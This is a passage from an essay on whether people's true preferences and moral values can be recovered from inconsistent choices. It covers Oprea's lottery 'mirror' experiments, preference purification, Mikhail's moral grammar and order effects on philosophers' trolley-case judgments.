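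The students' own explanations raise another doubt. Of those who changed a choice, 45.7 percent said they had made a mistake at first, but 38.4 percent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, since deliberation may have helped the second group understand their preferences. But if those students described themselves accurately, their original choices were not mistakes, and the experiment partly created the preferences it was meant to find.

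If reconsideration uncovers preferences that students already had, their final choices should agree more across sessions than their initial choices did. Agreement rose from 68.1 to 72.2 percent, and from 72.5 to 77.7 percent for students who saw the same amounts of money both times. This is some evidence of an underlying preference, but the gain is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies within a session.

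Reconsideration did not increase support for one rule. Under this rule, a 50-year-old investor choosing between a safe and a risky fund should choose the same way whether the choice comes alone or as part of a plan in which the investor turned down a safe portfolio at 35. Students broke the rule in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. This could be a real preference, since defenders of the Allais pattern also think it matters what a person gave up. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of that idea, that people who have given up a sure payment take more risks afterward, and found that about as many students changed in one direction as in the other. Students may have broken the rule for different reasons, and some may have had no reason.

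### Anomalies without risk

Ryan Oprea's experiment did not rely on people reconsidering their choices. People typically pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, attributes such choices to how people weigh probabilities and losses. According to the research blog Data Colada, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated these patterns.

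*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) compares lotteries with "mirrors". The mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is a certain payment of 10 percent of $25. It is worth $2.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, so anyone who values it at $4 has made an error. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors much as they did lotteries, often to the same degree. They even seemed averse to losses in tasks where they could not lose anything. The people who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them most strongly with lotteries.

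Oprea concludes that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something that comes in pieces. If so, the patterns are performance errors, and people may have no special preference for long shots. The inference assumes that participants understood that mirrors carry no risk, and that the same process produces the patterns in both tasks.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, dispute that the participants understood the task. They found that the three quarters who had made errors on the comprehension questions were responsible for the match between lotteries and mirrors. These participants also chose a plainly worse option five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies.

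Confusion could produce the match in two ways. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value it as a lottery, so a real taste for long shots would show up in both. Careless answers can also produce the same pattern without any such taste. If people guess between $0 and $25 for a mirror worth $2.50, they have far more room to guess too high than too low, and the reverse is true for a mirror worth $22.50. The average guess will then make small shares look overvalued and large ones undervalued.

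Oprea replies that even among participants who made no errors in training, those who made the most errors with mirrors showed the strongest patterns with lotteries. This suggests that difficulty affects how even careful people value lotteries, but it does not show how much of the pattern difficulty explains. The same correlation would appear if people shared a real taste for long shots and also differed in how badly they handled complicated sums.

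### Must there be a rational agent underneath?

Economists need to decide what to do with such results because they judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that never overrules anyone's choices. Option *x* counts as better for someone than *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. If they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, the rule does not rank them.

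This works even for people who choose in circles. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, they have to pick one, say A. This breaks the circle, since C does not count as better than A if the person has chosen A when C was available.

But the rule does not rank Ana's options, because she sometimes calls her friend and sometimes doesn't. To get further, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set aside choices when independent evidence shows that people did not properly take in the facts about their options. In an earlier paper on addiction, they gave the example of American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, although the cars come from the right. Stepping in front of a car in this way is not evidence that the visitors want to be hit.

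If Ana misses a call because she is so tired that she thinks it is Wednesday, we can set the choice aside on these grounds. That is harder if she knows her friend is waiting. Her brain may be working slowly, but she has the facts right, so there is no equivalent of the unseen car. The economist could still add exhaustion to the list of suspect conditions. That would favor K (keep promises) over T (keep promises unless tired), but only because the economist had already decided that her tired choices don't count.

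In a more ambitious project, many behavioral economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They object that it pictures a person as an inner rational agent, with stable preferences that do not depend on context, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

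Such an agent might not exist. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He can see both, knows how each will affect his weight, and makes no error of reasoning. If we took away every limit on his memory and attention, he might still want whichever was at the front. We could insist that he has a true preference between cake and fruit, but we couldn't find it by correcting his mistakes, because he made none.

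As Benjamin and colleagues report, the philosopher Daniel Hausman answers that we can talk about purified preferences without assuming that anyone has a rational agent inside them. He describes these preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most" to an actual person. This is a sensible way to understand what the students did when they revised their retirement plans. But the result then depends on whether the person affirms the account, which an extractor working from a brain scan alone would give them no chance to do.

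Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, also argues that we can purify preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the person. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and says that purification can appeal to the structural kind.

Beck's account avoids the doubtful psychology, but people can often make their attitudes fit together in more than one way, as Savage could. If nothing else about a person favors one way over another, there may be no fact about which one expresses their real preference until they decide.

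Infante and colleagues think public policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. For Ana, this might mean an assistant that lets her set a reminder at noon without judging whether she ought to want it. The designer would still have to decide whether she can switch it off at nine.

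## Is there a moral competence beneath moral judgments?

Experimenters can compare people's choices between gambles with exact rules, even if people dispute the rules. There is no agreed list of rules for right and wrong, but people make moral judgments quickly and often agree, so perhaps they follow rules they cannot state. If so, a moral judgment could be a mistake in applying those rules, as a garbled sentence can be a mistake in applying grammar, and an extractor could look for a person's values in the rules behind their judgments.

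### From grammar to justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice to a speaker's sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules. Similarly, people can tell that an arrangement is unfair, though everyday maxims may not capture the principles behind their judgments.

Rawls wanted a moral theory to fit people's considered judgments. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Considered judgments play much the same part in his theory as an ideal speaker's judgments play in Chomsky's.

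Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) turned the comparison into a research program. They propose that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions, and they credit Chomsky with the logic of the argument.

### How a moral grammar would work

John Mikhail has developed the most detailed version. His account deals with runaway-train cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, a boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can stop the boxcar only by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the hiker, although each act kills one person and saves five.

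On Mikhail's account, the mind gets from a description of the case to a verdict in roughly these steps:

1. It works out what causes what. In Push, the shove makes the boxcar hit the hiker, which stops the boxcar, which saves the five. In Switch, turning the boxcar saves the five and also makes it hit the man on the sidetrack.
2. It marks a death as a bad effect and the prevention of a death as a good one.
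3. It assumes that the bystander is aiming at the good effect. Whatever lies on the causal path to that effect is a means, and whatever lies off the path is a side effect.
4. It applies rules against killing and against battery, which is harmful contact with someone who hasn't agreed to it. The principle of double effect then allows an act that would otherwise break these rules if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and there is no better way to achieve the good.

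Pushing the hiker is forbidden because the boxcar stops only if it hits the hiker, so the battery is a means of saving the five. The hiker's death isn't strictly a means, since the five would live even if the hiker survived the collision, which is why the rule against battery matters. Flipping the switch is permissible because the five would be just as safe if the sidetrack were empty.

Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, reported three experiments with 125 people aged 18 to 60. Men and women largely agreed about which actions were permissible, and their judgments matched the theory's predictions. When asked to explain their judgments, participants offered widely different principles and consistently failed to state the ones that, according to the theory, they were using. Many seemed puzzled by the strength of their own intuitions.

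Mikhail and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's operative principles, which produce the judgments, from the express principles that the person gives as reasons. This distinction is useful to an extractor because it means that people's explanations of their judgments may be wrong. They also infer that nobody explicitly teaches principles that people cannot become aware of, so those principles must develop from an innate faculty. This inference is weaker, because children can learn a rule that nobody states. For example, they learn how close to stand to a stranger from the people around them, and the distance varies from place to place.

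Participants' intuitions also shifted when the researchers changed a few words to make participants picture the action differently. The theory allows for this because its rules apply to the action as a person pictures it. But psychologists often treat shifts caused by wording as errors. To tell which shifts reveal the rules and which are errors, we need to know which changes in wording describe a different act.

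Another question is what makes a set of rules someone's own. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) uses "intuition" to mean a disposition to make moral or legal judgments. If a moral grammar consists only of such dispositions, Kripke's error problem applies to it.

### Does belief get into the grammar?

In a 2007 article, the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob criticized the analogy between moral competence and grammar. They asked whether moral competence is separate from the rest of the mind, whether it has a structure like that of grammar, and whether moral differences between cultures resemble the settings that distinguish languages. They thought the evidence counted against the last two ideas. *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), a French report on a seminar that led to their article, grants that moral intuitions have an automatic, biologically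 determined part that people cannot inspect, but adds that these intuitions also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on the person's place in society.

Grammatical judgments seem to depend less on a person's other beliefs than moral judgments do. An atheist and a bishop can disagree about most things and still agree that "the cat the dog chased" is not a complete sentence. But if they disagree about when a human life begins, they may well disagree about whether a doctor has killed someone.

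A defender of moral grammar could answer that beliefs affect only the description to which the rules apply. The atheist and the bishop may share a rule against killing and differ about what counts as a person. This is plausible for some disagreements, but beliefs then explain much of the judgment and the grammar explains less. The answer is also hard to test, since almost any moral disagreement could count as a disagreement about description. Replying to other critics in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2011) called some objections premature because researchers know so little about moral psychology.

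The psychologist Joshua Greene doubts that there is a moral faculty. In *Can We Understand Moral Thinking* (2018), he argues that researchers are trying to understand moral thinking without understanding thinking in general. Even if there is no moral faculty, people could still have moral rules, just as a chess player knows the rules of chess without having a part of the brain that evolved for chess.

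### Asking in a different order

If moral judgments come from a stable set of rules, the order in which someone hears two cases shouldn't change their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. People who see Push first usually call pushing bad and then judge flipping the switch similarly, whereas people who see Switch first usually accept flipping the switch but still condemn pushing.

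In that study, the order also affected which principles philosophers accepted. At the end, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first said killing as a means is worse, as the principle of double effect implies, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. The experimenters also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed double effect when the order of both pairs encouraged them to distinguish the cases, compared with 28 percent when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among philosophers with doctorates who specialized or had competence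 in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

Schwitzgebel's simplest interpretation is that philosophers' skill lies in choosing principles to justify judgments they reached the same way as everybody else. The commenter Jeremy Pierce objected that finding principles to fit one's judgments about cases may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that someone could reach a true principle this way, but a principle that changes with the order of the questions cannot be what drives the judgments. Mikhail could accept this, because the principle that philosophers tick on a questionnaire is only an express principle. But the order of the questions also changed their judgments of the cases, which are what his theory is about.

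### Does expertise help?

Limited memory makes nested clauses hard to read, and pencil and paper help. If the order in which cases are presented interferes with moral judgment in the same way, more time, practice or warning should reduce its effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

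Participants rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, and the other was either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor that drops a person in front of the boxcar. The table shows how many people gave both cases the same rating.

| Group | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
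| Everyone who saw Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' shift looks larger than the other philosophers', but the difference could be due to chance. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the cases, were experts on them, or had held a stable opinion about them.

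Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before they could answer. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

The study also tested the effect of wording. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save 200 of 800 people from a disease and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32 percent of philosophers and 43 percent of non-philosophers chose the gamble. When the options described how many would die, 79 percent of philosophers and 83 percent of non-philosophers chose it. These percentages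 combine responses to the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people's second answers moved toward the answers that the opposite wording had produced. They use this to respond to the objection that some people may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make their choices reasonable. If that were the explanation, they argue, the wording should have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second.

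These results count against a simple performance explanation, but not every version of one. Fifteen seconds is a short time to examine a moral belief, and expertise may help only if it addresses the cause of the shift. If people shift because they want their answers to be consistent, further thought could strengthen the effect. When a reader suggested warning philosophers about the effect, Schwitzgebel said a warning might reduce it, or might amplify it for this reason. Seeing Push first may also have given some people a good reason to change their minds, if it made them notice that flipping the switch kills someone too. That is less likely for the 77 percent of philosophers who already knew the cases.

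In the 2015 study, the order of the trolley cases no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect. 59 percent endorsed it when Switch came first, and 62 percent when it came second. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects on judgments of cases.

The instability also has a pattern. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only when a case they reject comes immediately before. The 2015 ratings broadly agree. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. A linguist might treat Push as a clear case, fit the grammar to it, and accept whatever the grammar implies about Switch. But a judgment can be stable and still be wrong, like the child's 57 for 81 − 38, and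 philosophers disagree most sharply about whether the stable judgment, the one about Push, is a mistake.

### The hiker on the footbridge

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should not trust the refusal to push. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, so it would be unsurprising if we had evolved a strong aversion to hurting people this way. Railroad switches are too recent for us to have evolved an aversion to using them. Singer argues that how our ancestors killed has no bearing on whether one death is better than five. Greene similarly attributes the refusal largely to an automatic emotional response, which conflicts with slower reasoning about how many people will live.

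Mikhail thinks the refusal comes from a principle. So does the philosopher Frances Kamm, though her principle differs from double effect. Allman and Woodward contrast two extreme attitudes to moral intuitions in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care about Them*. They cite Singer for the suggestion that intuitions are only a store of misinformation and unjustified biases, and Kamm for a method that treats a moral theory as hardly acceptable unless it agrees with intuitions.

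Brain imaging cannot easily settle this. Greene and his colleagues found in 2001 that brain regions associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like Push than when they considered cases like Switch. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report the reply from defenders of moral grammar that a judgment requires computing who did what, and with what intention. On this view, the mind has to represent the push as using the hiker before anyone can be horrified by it. Greene could agree and still say that the horror is a bad guide to right and wrong.

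The ratings from 2015 show the difficulty more precisely.

| Case | Hitting the victim is a means | Physical contact | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | Yes | 5.3 |
| Drop | Yes | No | 4.5 |
| Switch | No | No | 3.7 |

Drop, unlike Switch, uses the victim as a means, and Push adds physical contact to Drop. Each change makes people judge the act 0.8 points worse, so neither contact nor double effect alone can explain the whole gap between Push and Switch.

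Someone who follows Singer can count both steps as errors, because neither changes how many people die. Someone who follows Mikhail can count the step from Switch to Drop as a product of the moral grammar and the step from Drop to Push as interference, much as tiredness interferes with rule K. A third person might think that pushing someone by hand really is worse than pulling a lever, and count both steps as competence. All three would predict the same ratings, so we can't use the ratings to settle their disagreement about which considerations ought to affect a moral judgment.

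We might ask people which steps they endorse. About 60 percent of the philosophers in the study said that harming someone face to face is morally the same as harming them less personally, and about 60 percent endorsed double effect. So the majority's stated principles support Mikhail's way of sorting the steps. But nearly 40 percent rejected double effect, and the 2012 study found that far more would reject it after seeing the cases in a different order.

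Reflection does not clearly favor one side either. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) reports that people gave more utilitarian answers, which favor saving the greater number, after working on math problems that have tempting wrong answers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, by contrast, participants asked to reflect rated pushing and dropping as worse than the other participants did, and only 39 percent of them gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. So even if we agreed to trust people's reflective judgments, we would still have to choose how to make them reflect.

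Mikhail and Singer could also both be largely right. People's moral grammar might forbid using someone as a means, as Mikhail describes, and that rule might be faulty, like the rule of the child who never borrows in subtraction. A competence theory of morality would then describe the rule correctly without showing that anyone should follow it. Singer and Kamm disagree about what standard to judge the rule by.

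Rawls did not expect a theory of grammar to change people's sense of correct English very much, but he thought that people who learned the principles behind their moral judgments might want to revise those judgments. Suppose Ana learns from an extractor that she finds pushing worse than using the trapdoor only because of the physical contact. She may be embarrassed and say that contact shouldn't matter. If she learns that she objects to using a man to stop a train, she may say that this is exactly her objection. Her answers would be a reason to discount one influence on her judgment and keep the other, even if Singer would discount both.

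But her answer about using people may depend on which case she heard first. The extractor could ask her again a month later with the cases in the opposite order and, if her answer changes, show her both answers. She may then choose one, or find that she has no settled view about using one person to save five.
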